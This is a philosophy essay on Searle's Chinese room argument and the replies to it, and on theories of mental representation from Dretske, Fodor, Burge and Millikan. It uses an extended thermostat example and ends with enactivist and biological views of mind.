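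Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another and for choosing which symbols to hand back. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

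The same people also pass in stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages look equally good from the outside, but he understands only the English stories. When he handles the Chinese he is doing what a computer does, so a computer running the same program has nothing more that would let it understand the Chinese stories.

Searle later put the argument in more general terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his version from 2010. It comes to this:

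1. Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols, and the operations depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Formal operations are not enough, by themselves, to produce content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

Few people would deny that minds have contents. Searle points out that the belief that it is raining has no particular shape, since people can express it in many languages. Most of the dispute is about his claim that form is not enough for content. The Chinese room is meant as an example of form without content, so the argument depends on whether the room lacks understanding.

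Searle denies only that running a program is what produces thinking. His argument allows for thinking machines, and even for thinking computers if a computer is anything that we can describe as running a program, because he accepts that our brains fit that description too. The argument applies to a thermostat controlled by a chip, but not to the brass-and-steel one, which runs no program.

Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding. By 2010 he was also stating its conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support a conclusion about consciousness.

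Searle insists that the computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he has of German. Several critics said that Schank's program was too small or crude, and that the argument would not apply to later programs. Searle replied that he could follow the rules of any program, whatever its size. With ten times as many rule books, he would have more work to do and would still not know what a single Chinese word meant.

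### Could the whole room understand?

According to the best-known reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer. The whole system, which includes the rule books, scratch paper and stored symbols, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

Searle answers by imagining that he memorises all the rules and symbols, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors instead of in the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. If he doesn't understand, he says, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

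This inference is weak because part of a person may do something that the person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland. When we catch a cricket ball, parts of our brains may solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics that most cricketers couldn't do if asked.

Dennett thinks that Searle has misunderstood the reply altogether. In an exchange with him in The New York Review of Books, Dennett said that its defenders attribute the new powers to the whole system, and that nobody claims the rule books give them to the man. Looking for them in the man is a category mistake, ascribing a property to the wrong sort of thing. Dennett also says that he understands English but his brain does not. Searle finds this as implausible as saying that you digest pizza but your stomach doesn't.

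The philosopher David Cole argues that if the room could hold a full conversation, its answers would not be Searle's, even to simple questions in Chinese about how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast. A single program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and deny in each that it knew the other. Cole concludes that if anyone understood the questions, it would be somebody other than Searle, with beliefs that came from the program. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply, because the mind would be neither the man nor the room, much as a character in a video game is not the console.

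These replies show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the room lacks understanding, but they don't show that it has any. Searle objects that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that we could also describe a stomach as processing information, so by the same standard it would have to understand something. But we could describe what a stomach does in a great many equally arbitrary ways, whereas McCarthy's ciphers suggest that very few interpretations would make sense of a long conversation in Chinese.

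### Adding a camera and limbs

Other critics conceded that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is. Most of us know because we have seen, cooked or eaten one. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. They argued that such a robot would understand what its symbols meant. This is the robot reply, and Dennett's enriched thermostat is a simpler machine of the same kind.

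Searle first responds that anyone who makes this reply has already given up strong AI. If a computer needs a camera and limbs to understand, then understanding takes more than running the right program.

Searle then repeats the thought experiment with himself inside the robot, where he receives more Chinese symbols and more rules in English for dealing with them. Some of the symbols now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out make motors move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. The camera has only given him more symbols. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

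Suppose Searle likewise takes the place of the enriched thermostat's controller. When the strip bends far enough, a card with a squiggle drops through a slot. When the eye detects somebody shivering, a different card drops through another slot. Following his rule book, he pushes out a third card when these two arrive together, and this starts the furnace. With ten sensors he would have ten slots and many more combinations of cards to look up, but he would still have no idea that he was heating a house.

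Here too, we may not be able to infer anything about the machine from what Searle knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees. The robot might reply that it sees an old friend, while Searle, if we phoned him inside it, would complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot smashed up Tokyo while Searle was following the rules, he wouldn't be guilty, because he isn't the one who did it.

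The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that Searle would soon work out what the symbols meant if he began acting in the world of Chinese speakers. Dennett made a related suggestion in 1980, when he asked what would happen if the robot were Searle's own body. Searle agreed that in some versions of the story he would learn the meanings. If his rules required him to pass the salt whenever someone held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant. But he would then be doing more than running the program, because he would be attaching a meaning to the sign.

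That answers the defender of strong AI, who must say that anyone running the right program already understands. It is less effective against an engineer who wants to build a robot that learns, because Searle has admitted that the connections between signs and things can be enough for a learner to find out what the signs mean. To answer the engineer, he would have to add that only something that already has intentionality can learn in this way, which the story of the room doesn't show.

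Searle also accepts that a robot might look and behave so much like a person that we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, and he says we would be right to do so as long as we knew nothing more about it. We credit dogs and apes with minds partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours and we assume that similar causes are at work inside. If we then found that a program accounted for everything the robot did, we would withdraw the judgment and regard it as an ingenious dummy. So for Searle, behaviour is evidence of a mind, but facts about the mechanism can override that evidence. Whether finding a program would override it depends on whether running a program excludes understanding, and Searle's argument shows at most that running a program doesn't guarantee understanding.

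### Harnad: a camera is not a program

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, accepts Searle's case against programs but not his case against robots. In 1990 he called the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She could look up every word but would find only more words. Harnad proposed that some basic symbols must be connected to an ability to pick out things by sensing them. A system that could recognise horses and stripes in this way could learn from a description alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise one by sight.

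Transduction, the conversion of one form of energy into another, bears on Searle's robot. A camera, for example, turns light into an electrical signal. Transduction is not symbol manipulation. A program can describe how a camera responds to light, but running that program on a computer in a dark cupboard doesn't detect any light.

Harnad argues that this makes the thought experiment fail. The Chinese room is persuasive because Searle does everything the computer does and still doesn't understand. In the robot, he does only part of the work, and the camera does the rest. To take over the camera's job as well, he would have to detect the light himself. If he did that with his own eyes, he would see what was in front of the robot. If he only receives the camera's output, we can say that he is one part of a larger system, and his ignorance doesn't settle what the whole robot understands.

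This is a good objection to the way Searle argues, but it doesn't show that transduction produces meaning. A plain thermostat is little more than a transducer. Its metal strip turns warmth into movement without using symbols. If that were enough for understanding, we would not need to add any sensors. Harnad requires much more, including the ability to sort things into categories and to combine their names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding.

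### Fodor: the right kind of connection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was one of the main developers of the view that thinking is computation. In his commentary on Searle, published with the article in 1980, he nevertheless agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that a computer could have beliefs about the world if its symbols had the right causal connections to things in the world. He argued that a connection passing through a little man in the robot's head is not the right kind, and that it is a fallacy to conclude from this one case that no connection would work.

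Fodor admitted that he couldn't say which connections were the right ones. Searle replied with a dilemma. Suppose that egg foo yung, a Chinese dish, reliably causes a certain symbol to appear in the room. If the man doesn't learn from this what the symbol means, the connection has added nothing to his understanding. If he does, it has helped only by producing a mental state in him, such as an awareness that the dish causes the symbol, and we are then explaining intentionality by appealing to more intentionality.

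The dilemma assumes that a symbol can't mean anything to a system unless something in the system knows what the symbol is connected to. Fodor can reject this. On his view, a state is about egg foo yung because of how it is connected to the dish, and nothing in the system has to know about the connection. People seem to work this way too, since they can think about hamburgers without knowing anything about how light from a hamburger affects their nerves.

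Searle has a further reason for discounting outside connections. When he looks at a tree, light from it sets off events in his brain that produce a visual experience. If the same events took place with no tree there, he would have exactly the same experience, but it would be a hallucination. He infers that events in the brain determine what the experience is about, in at least one important sense, and that the outside world determines only whether he is right. Even a brain in a vat, he says, could have all his present mental states, although most of its beliefs would be false.

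Hilary Putnam argued for the opposite conclusion. He said that a brain that had always lived in a vat, with a computer feeding it signals, could not wonder whether it was in a vat, because its word "vat" would have no connection to real vats. Dennett argues similarly about the thermostat and its boiler.

Searle's hallucinated tree shows that you can have an experience of a tree when there is no tree in front of you. But people who hallucinate trees have usually seen real ones, and that past contact could be what makes the experience one of a tree. To show that outside connections are irrelevant, Searle would need a case in which there had never been any, and he and Putnam disagree about that case.

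In 1991 Fodor changed his answer and argued that a machine runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, so a man who reads the rules and carries them out isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" criticism of his argument. Fodor's view also conflicts with computer science, which has always treated a person with a rule book and a pencil as able to carry out a computation.

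### What brains have and programs lack

In Searle's own account of thinking, certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, so any other machine that produces it must have causal powers equivalent to the brain's. The only causal power a program has as such, he argues, is to produce its own next stage when it runs. Anything else that happens depends on the material it runs on, and the same program can run on very different materials. He cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

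Some critics suggested a program that copied every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces it with a set of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, and a man follows instructions to open and close the valves until the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle says the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he can no longer rely on his own failure to understand Chinese, since the man at the valves is only helping the system run. We have to share his conviction that plumbing doesn't understand, and Leibniz asked much the same of people who imagined visiting his mill.

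Searle compares such cases with simulations of the weather. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison works if understanding resembles rain but fails if it resembles arithmetic, because a computer that simulates someone adding 2 and 2 does arrive at 4. Searle responds that the computer has no idea that its "4" means 4, so it counts as adding only for the people who use it. This response depends on his earlier claim that form is not enough for content, rather than on the comparison with rain.

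Searle therefore thinks the property essential to a mind is material and is not a quantity. He accuses his opponents of believing in something like a soul, because they hold that the mind is a program and that the brain it runs on doesn't matter. He thinks the brain causes mental states and that they are also features of the brain. Similarly, a tyre's resistance to punctures depends on the microscopic structure of the rubber and is also a feature of the whole tyre. More rubber molecules wouldn't make a tyre if they were arranged as a puddle, and more parts would help produce a mind only if they brought the right causal powers.

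Searle never says which causal powers are the right ones. He admitted in 1980 that he didn't know how the brain produces mental states, and added that apparently nobody else did either. In the abstract of his article, he describes the requirement of equivalent powers as a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce intentionality. It amounts to saying that whatever produces an effect must be able to produce it, which is true but doesn't tell us whether silicon qualifies. Later biological accounts, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth's, try to be more specific.

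The gap matters most in a case that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn put to Searle. Suppose surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to inputs exactly as the old cells did. You would go on talking just as you do now, but Pylyshyn suggested that on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle replied that he had never claimed to prove that chips could not have intentionality, and that whether they have the necessary powers is an empirical question.

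But it is hard to see what experiment could answer the question. By hypothesis the person with chips behaves as before, and Searle doesn't accept behaviour as proof. We also can't check the chips for the right causal powers until somebody says what those powers are. Yet Searle is confident that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, which by his own account is also an empirical claim. Someone who wanted to make a thermostat think would learn from him that a better program is not enough and that a camera which only supplies more symbols won't help, but not how to tell whether any other component would.

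## Dretske, Fodor and Burge: which additions could produce representation

Other philosophers have tried to say which additions would help a thermostat think. They agree with Searle that most would achieve nothing, but they think a few would make a difference in kind, and that an engineer could describe them.

In *The structure of the space of possible minds* (1984), which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman thought that the space of possible systems, with thermostats among the simplest, contains many discontinuities. He wrote that it is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", rejecting both a smooth slope from things without minds to things with them and a single boundary between the two. He wanted researchers to give up looking for an essence of mind and compare in detail what different systems can do, including internal processes such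 as recognising a face.

Small discontinuities are easy to find. Giving a thermostat memory for one reading lets it compare tonight's temperature with last night's, which finer measurement alone would never let it do. But few people would say that storing a reading gives it a mind. Sloman's picture leaves open which discontinuity separates a state that merely varies with the temperature from a state that represents it. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Tyler Burge each proposed an answer.

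### A recipe for thought

Dretske accepted much of what Searle said about computers. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) argued that symbols are information only if they are relevant to whatever manipulates them. *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes his strategy as granting Searle's point about the Chinese room and then asking what we would have to add to computation.

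Dretske (2009), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, says an explanation of thought should be like a recipe. A recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, because such a recipe wouldn't help anyone understand what candy is. Likewise, a recipe for thought can't include anything that already thinks. Dretske also excludes other people's attitudes and explanatory stances. That rules out Dennett's intentional stance, since whoever adopts it must already be able to think.

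Dretske allows ingredients that have intentionality, because he thinks some devices sold in hardware shops already have it. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out his argument that even a compass has original intentionality, the more common name for what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality. A compass indicates magnetic north. Polar bears live there, but the compass doesn't indicate where polar bears live, since it wouldn't point to them if they moved. Statements about beliefs behave similarly. Jay can believe that Peter Parker is a college student without believing that Spiderman is one, although they are the same person.

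The same argument works for a thermostat. If the living room and the mayor's office are both at 19 °C, the bend of the strip indicates the temperature of the living room but not that of the mayor's office.

This test is too easy to pass, however. A stone passes it, because its warmth depends on the sunlight falling on it and not on whatever else is equally warm. Tonneau, in *Review of Ramsey*, notes that defining representation too broadly has absurd results, such as that a climber's blood represents elevation. Dretske could accept such results, since he thinks original intentionality is common. But so far nothing in the stone or the compass can be false, as a belief can. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, quotes Dretske defending the importance of this power to misrepresent. A state misrepresents, in this sense, when it is wrong about the world by the system's own standard, not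 only by a user's.

### The bacterium and the magnet

Some bacteria contain chains of magnetic minerals that line them up with the earth's magnetic field like compass needles. According to Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*, the field lines slope, so a bacterium that swims along them heads towards the mud. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) adds that these bacteria swim north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern. In both hemispheres, this takes them down to water with the oxygen level they prefer.

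In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske describes a southern bacterium that is moved to northern waters and swims up towards the surface, where the oxygen can kill it. A bar magnet can also draw a bacterium to its death. The bacterium's internal magnet has misrepresented the water if its job is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if its job is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, which it has done perfectly. The bacterium needs to avoid oxygen, but Dretske points out that a mechanism can serve this need without having the job of indicating oxygen. He thinks nothing in such a simple creature gives us reason to prefer the description on which it makes a mistake.

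We also can't tell what a bacterium's magnet is for from the direction it points. Researchers in New England found a bacterium that swims south when its neighbours swim north. Its magnet might be faulty, or it might serve some other purpose.

### One cue, two cues and new cues

A thermostat whose only sensor is a metal strip is in the same position as the bacterium. When the strip cools to 19.5 °C, the thermostat enters an internal state, R, that starts the furnace. If a draught cools the strip to that temperature while the rest of the room stays at 21 °C, the householder will say, as with McCarthy's candle, that the thermostat is wrong about the room. But R indicates that the strip is cold, which is true. A stuck contact might make R wrong about the strip, but R can't be wrong about the room because nothing in the device makes R about anything beyond the strip.

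Suppose the thermostat also has a sensor that detects shivering, and either a cold strip or a shivering person can produce R. Cold rooms now produce R in two ways, so R might be about what the two have in common, the coldness of the room. If actors rehearsing a shipwreck scene in a room at 22 °C start the furnace by shivering, R would then seem to be mistaken. But R could also indicate "the strip is cold or somebody is shivering", in which case it is correct.

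Fodor named this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a mental symbol for dogs that a blow to the head can also cause. If a symbol means whatever causes it, this one seems to mean "dog or blow to the head". The philosopher Robert Cummins discusses the same problem in *Covariance II* with a symbol for cats that some non-cats also cause. Adding sensors doesn't solve the problem. With a hundred of them, R would indicate a hundred conditions joined by "or", and it would still never be wrong.

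A looser link between states and the world would allow error. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, note that if a belief only has to be positively correlated with what it is about, it can occur when it is false. But R is correlated with the "or" list as well as with cold rooms, so we still need a reason to say that it represents cold rooms and not the list. They look for that reason in natural selection, and identify conditions under which selection leads organisms to form a belief about X and not about "X or Y".

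Dretske looks for the reason in learning. Suppose the thermostat had a microphone, a camera facing the window and a memory, and could change its own list of cues. At first, the strip and the shivering produce R. After a few weeks, frost on the window and the sound of wind in the chimney also produce it. Then the actors move in, and shivering stops producing it. A definite list of cues produces R on any one evening, but the list changes over time. Dretske argues that the only thing R can have had the function of indicating throughout is that the room is cold, since that is what the cues were cues for. So if the sound of wind produces R on a mild night and the furnace starts, R misrepresents the room as cold.

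A critic could extend the list to every cue the device could ever learn. R would then mean "some learnable cue is present", which is true every time R occurs. But it is also true in many warm rooms. And unlike the coldness of the room, it doesn't explain why the thermostat started using the wind as a cue or stopped using the shivering.

It is harder to say what teaches the thermostat which cues to keep. If it keeps the ones that occur when the strip is cold, R seems to be about the strip after all. If it learns from occupants who press a button marked "too cold", R might be about the button, or about people who are going to complain. A similar problem arises for animals, which also learn from signals such as discomfort. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* argues that no account of this kind picks out a single precise content, since any relation a state has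 to cows it also has to undetached parts of cows. Learning is a good reason to say that R is about more than any one cue, but it doesn't settle exactly what R is about.

### Who did the wiring?

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asks why the internal state starts the furnace rather than, say, ringing a bell. When the room cools to 19.5 °C and the furnace starts, the fall in temperature is what he calls the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever set up the connection between the strip and the furnace. In another example, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer's mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes.

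In an ordinary thermostat, an engineer connected the strip to the furnace. She chose the strip because its bend indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps explain the wiring, but only because she knew about it. In the learning thermostat, the sound of wind in the chimney became connected to the furnace because it went with cold rooms. What the sound indicates therefore explains why it starts the furnace, even though nobody had to know what it indicates. Dretske thinks that beliefs explain what we do in this way. He doesn't extend this to instincts. An animal born with a connection has it because of what happened to its ancestors, so it isn't acting on anything that its own states came to mean.

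Someone still had to design the learning thermostat, but she didn't choose the wind as a cue and may never have thought of it. A more serious doubt is whether indication explains the wiring. The device recorded only that certain signals had occurred together on certain nights, and its wiring would have turned out the same if that had been a coincidence. Dretske can answer that a reliable link between wind and cold explains why the signals kept occurring together, but then the link explains the wiring only indirectly.

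Lockery (1989) complains instead that Dretske is interested in simple systems only as models of human intentionality. Several quite different notions of representation may be useful in explaining adaptive behaviour. If so, a bacterium might have representational states that are nothing like beliefs.

Ruth Millikan explains meaning by the role that representations play in organisms' lives and by the organisms' evolutionary history, according to Polo Camacho and Symons (2021) in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood are the reason there are hearts now. Likewise, the bacterium's ancestors survived because their magnets led them away from oxygen, and pointing north was useful only as a means to that. On her view, according to the lecture notes *PHL471*, the magnet therefore represents the direction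 away from oxygen, not north. So, unlike Dretske, she can say that a bacterium misled by a bar magnet has misrepresented the water. But she lists six differences between the bacterium's representations and ours, including our use of inference and negation. Thermostats have no biological ancestors, but on her account they can get their functions from their makers' intentions.

### Fodor: properties that no sensor detects

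Fodor thought that even a perfectly reliable response to the environment might require no representation. He wrote *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986) to answer the worry that if we explain people's behaviour by their mental representations, nothing will stop us from doing the same for single-celled animals. His answer depends on what kind of property a creature can respond to.

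We can explain a paramecium's response to light by citing the light and the laws of nature that connect its intensity with what happens in a cell. People also respond to properties that appear in no such laws, such as Fodor's example of being a crumpled shirt. There are laws about how cloth reflects light, but none about crumpled shirts as such, which may be any colour and lie in any position. To respond to one, you must detect properties that do affect your eyes and work out from them that you are looking at a crumpled shirt. Fodor argues that this requires an internal state that represents the thing as a crumpled shirt. According to the blog The Grice Club (2020), he was particularly impressed by people's sensitivity to indefinitely many properties that are neither local nor physical.

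By this standard, a thermostat with a thousand sensors is no closer to representing anything than one with a single strip if every sensor responds lawfully to heat, light or humidity. A hotel's controller that heats only the rooms guests have paid for seems a better candidate, because guests can pay with coins, cards or a promise, and no law connects payment with the state of any sensor.

However, the controller may only be checking a file for the word "paid". The letters in the file would then explain everything it does, and the room would get warm even if a clerk had typed the word by mistake. Similarly, a vending machine responds to size and weight, though it seems to respond to whether something is money, so it will accept a metal disc with the same size and weight as a coin.

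Counterfeit money fools people too, so the possibility of error doesn't separate us from the vending machine. But a person who suspects a coin can examine the date, ask where it came from or take it to a bank, and no fixed list covers all the evidence she might use. Fodor's test therefore depends, like Dretske's, on a response that isn't limited to a fixed list of cues. Fodor asks what a system can do now, whereas Dretske asks how it acquired that ability.

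### Burge: one property, many appearances

Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) argues that representation begins with perception. *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* reports that he distinguishes representation from merely carrying information and from correlating with something in the environment in a biologically useful way. He still attributes representation to infants and many animals, because they perceive things and so have states that can be accurate or inaccurate.

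What marks perception off from mere sensitivity is perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a property as the same although its effect on the senses changes. Suppose that a woman 1.8 metres tall walks away from you. The angle that she takes up in your field of view, in radians, is roughly her height divided by her distance:

- at 5 metres, 1.8 ÷ 5 = 0.36;
- at 10 metres, 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.18.

When a woman walks away from you and doubles her distance, her image on your retina shrinks by half, but you don't see her shrink. Your visual system somehow takes distance into account, as if it multiplied each angle by the distance and got the same height both times. A creature that registered only the size of the image could not distinguish a woman walking away from one getting smaller.

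Burge uses this distinction against accounts like Millikan's. A rabbit that runs whenever the grass moves may be wrong about a predator nine times out of ten and still live longer than a rabbit that waits to find out. Its alarm state serves its biological function well while usually being inaccurate, so Burge concludes that accuracy is not the same as biological success. Millikan can reply that a function need not succeed often. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive, usually when there is no danger, but the slap exists because the danger was sometimes real. Her reply explains how a frequent false alarm can be false. Burge objects that we also need to explain why accuracy matters, and that an alarm's contribution to survival doesn't explain this.

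An engineer could easily imitate constancy. Sunlight warms a thermostat on the wall more than it warms the room, so a light sensor could measure the sunlight and a chip could subtract one degree from the thermometer's reading for every 100 watts per square metre. If the thermometer reads 23 °C in sunlight of 300 watts per square metre, the chip calculates a room temperature of 20 °C. At night, a reading of 20 °C gives the same result. The design even allows for an illusion. If somebody shines an equally bright but cool lamp on the light sensor at night, the chip subtracts three degrees from a correct reading and starts the furnace when the room is already warm enough.

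One subtraction seems too little to turn a thermostat into a perceiver. According to Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that in perception an organism attributes properties to objects in its environment. He can therefore reply that the thermostat has a corrected number but no state that picks out one thing from another. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that constancy alone isn't enough for perception. Liang (2018), in *Is Perception the Origin of Objectivity?*, also doubts that Burge has found the most primitive form of objective representation, and argues that perceiving the external world, especially by sight, is not that form.

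### The same thermostat under each test

Suppose that a hotel can buy one model of thermostat with various additions. The table shows how each version fares under the three philosophers' tests:

| Version | Dretske: does it learn new cues? | Fodor: does it respond to properties outside the laws? | Burge: does it perceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip only | no | no | no |
| Ten fixed sensors, any of which starts the furnace | no | no | no |
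| Correction for sunlight | no | no | no, but it has a simple form of constancy |
| Heating only for guests who have paid | no | only if it can use open-ended evidence | no |
| Learning new cues for cold | yes | no, because coldness affects sensors lawfully | not for this reason alone |

The number of sensors doesn't count towards representation on Dretske's, Fodor's or Burge's test. Each test requires a different addition, and a designer could include one without the others, which fits Sloman's picture better than the idea of a single dividing line. Fodor and Dretske also ask somewhat different questions, since Fodor asks when we need representations to explain behaviour, while Dretske asks what gives a state its content.

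Learning, constancy and open-ended evidence all give a system more than one way to reach the same state. Jonathan Bennett made this common feature into a condition for explaining behaviour by beliefs. His *Folk-Psychological Explanations* (1991) uses a thermostat to illustrate the pattern of doing what you think will get you what you want, and adds a "unity condition", which Chalmers, in *Part 5* of an annotated bibliography, summarises as the absence of any single mechanism behind the behaviour. We gain nothing by mentioning beliefs if one mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. But if many mechanisms produce the same behaviour, and only the coldness of the room connects them, a description that leaves out the coldness misses that connection.

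Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a problem for Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Perhaps nothing has the colours we see, in which case our experience of colour is wrong in the same way every time. Accounts that explain what a state means by what it tracks have difficulty allowing for this. They easily explain a thermostat that is occasionally wrong about the room's temperature, but if its states were wrong in the same way every night, it would be natural to reinterpret them as about whatever they did track.

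### Swampman

Dretske's and Millikan's accounts depend on a system's past, which makes them vulnerable to an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagines that lightning in a swamp destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree nearby into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. But Swampman has learned nothing and has no ancestors, so none of his states has a function of Millikan's kind, and none of his internal connections formed in the way Dretske requires. On both accounts, he seems to have no beliefs, even though he behaves just as Davidson would.

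Lightning could also strike a scrapyard and produce a duplicate of the learning thermostat. The duplicate would heat a house just as well, and inspecting its parts would not distinguish it from the original. If only the original's states are about the room, then their meaning comes from how the thermostat came to be organised as it is, not from complexity of amount or complexity of organisation.

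Davidson and Millikan both accept that Swampman would have no beliefs. On Davidson's view, Swampman can't even recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske tried to make this easier to believe by imagining a storm that produces a near-copy of his old Toyota, in which the pointer on the fuel gauge doesn't respond to the fuel. Nobody made this gauge to measure fuel, and it has never done so, so we can't call it broken, even though we would like to. The example works well for the word "broken" but is less persuasive about Swampman, who seems to be thinking and not merely to resemble something that does.

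David Papineau and other defenders of biological accounts compare belief with water. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted the same would not refute them. Likewise, if all actual beliefs have a history of selection or learning, an imaginary creature without such a history is no counterexample. But water's composition explains what it does, whereas Swampman's lack of a past makes no difference to what he does next.

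Dretske's account also allows Swampman to acquire beliefs fairly soon, since he can start learning once he leaves the swamp. Another option is to ignore history, as Fodor's test does, and consider only what a system can do now. Burge can't ignore history so easily, because on his account too, what a perception is about depends on causal relations to things in the environment.

Copying software raises a milder version of the problem. A manufacturer could copy the settings of a trained thermostat into a thousand new ones, none of which has learned anything. Unlike the lightning strike, this is no coincidence, since wind starts the furnace in the copies because wind came with cold in the first house. A supporter of Dretske might therefore say that the copies inherit the meaning along with the settings. But this explanation relies on what happened to another device, and Dretske refused to count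 instincts as beliefs because their explanation relies on what happened to an animal's ancestors.

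## Other critics of strong AI: Jonas, Dreyfus, Haugeland, Ross and Penrose

On Dretske's account, the learning thermostat can be wrong about the room. If its error lets the house freeze and the pipes burst, the householder pays for the repairs, but the thermostat is unharmed. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that having nothing at stake separates every feedback device from every living thing.

### Nothing at stake

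Jonas published "A Critique of Cybernetics" in 1953 and reprinted a version of it in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. He was answering the 1943 essay that counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful. He argued that the torpedo has no purpose of its own and only serves the purpose of the people who fired it.

A feedback device needs a sensor, a motor and a connection between them. Jonas said that an animal also has needs. A fox that could see and run but wanted nothing would have no reason to chase what it saw. He traced these needs to metabolism. An organism must constantly replace the material in its body to go on existing. A thermostat keeps the brass and steel it was made with and still exists after months switched off, whereas an animal normally dies if its metabolism stops.

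More sensors or more computing power would give the thermostat more information about the house, but not a stake in what happens there. On Jonas's view, an addition would help only if it made the device's existence depend on what the device did.

The contrast isn't perfectly sharp. Tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long, can dry out, spend years with no measurable metabolism and revive when they get wet. A dried tardigrade exists while at rest, much as a switched-off thermostat does. A bigger difficulty is how Jonas knows that an organism has purposes and doesn't merely behave as if it had them. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he based his case for the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of experience as we live through it, not on scientific explanation. We know what needing something is like because we are living bodies ourselves. That works well for people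 and fairly well for foxes, but we can recognise much less of our own experience in a bacterium.

The philosopher Evan Thompson took up Jonas's idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), one of the main statements of enactivism. Enactivists hold that a mind consists in how a living creature deals with its surroundings, rather than in a model of them inside its head. Thompson starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced. A cell's membrane, for example, holds in the chemicals whose reactions build the membrane. Thompson describes a bacterium swimming towards sugar as sense-making. We can say what sugar is from chemistry alone, but it is food only in relation to something that has to feed itself.

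Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone doesn't give a cell a reason to avoid trouble before it becomes fatal, because a cell either keeps producing itself or falls apart. He added the requirement that an organism detect how close it is to the limits of survival and act to stay away from them, which Thompson accepted. Such an organism uses negative feedback, as a thermostat does, but it regulates what keeps it in existence rather than the temperature of a room.

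Enactivism also counts it as a failure when the magnetic bacterium swims up into the oxygen, a case in which Dretske saw no clear mistake. The bacterium fails by its own standard, whatever its magnet is for. But this is a standard of success, not of truth. A tree has a stake in getting sunlight, but few people would infer that it has beliefs about the sun.

### Life and experience

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) rejects the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. This suggests where to look for the causal powers that Searle left unspecified. In his wider work, Seth describes a brain that constantly predicts and regulates the state of its own body, including its temperature, and he takes emotions and moods to be how this regulation feels from the inside.

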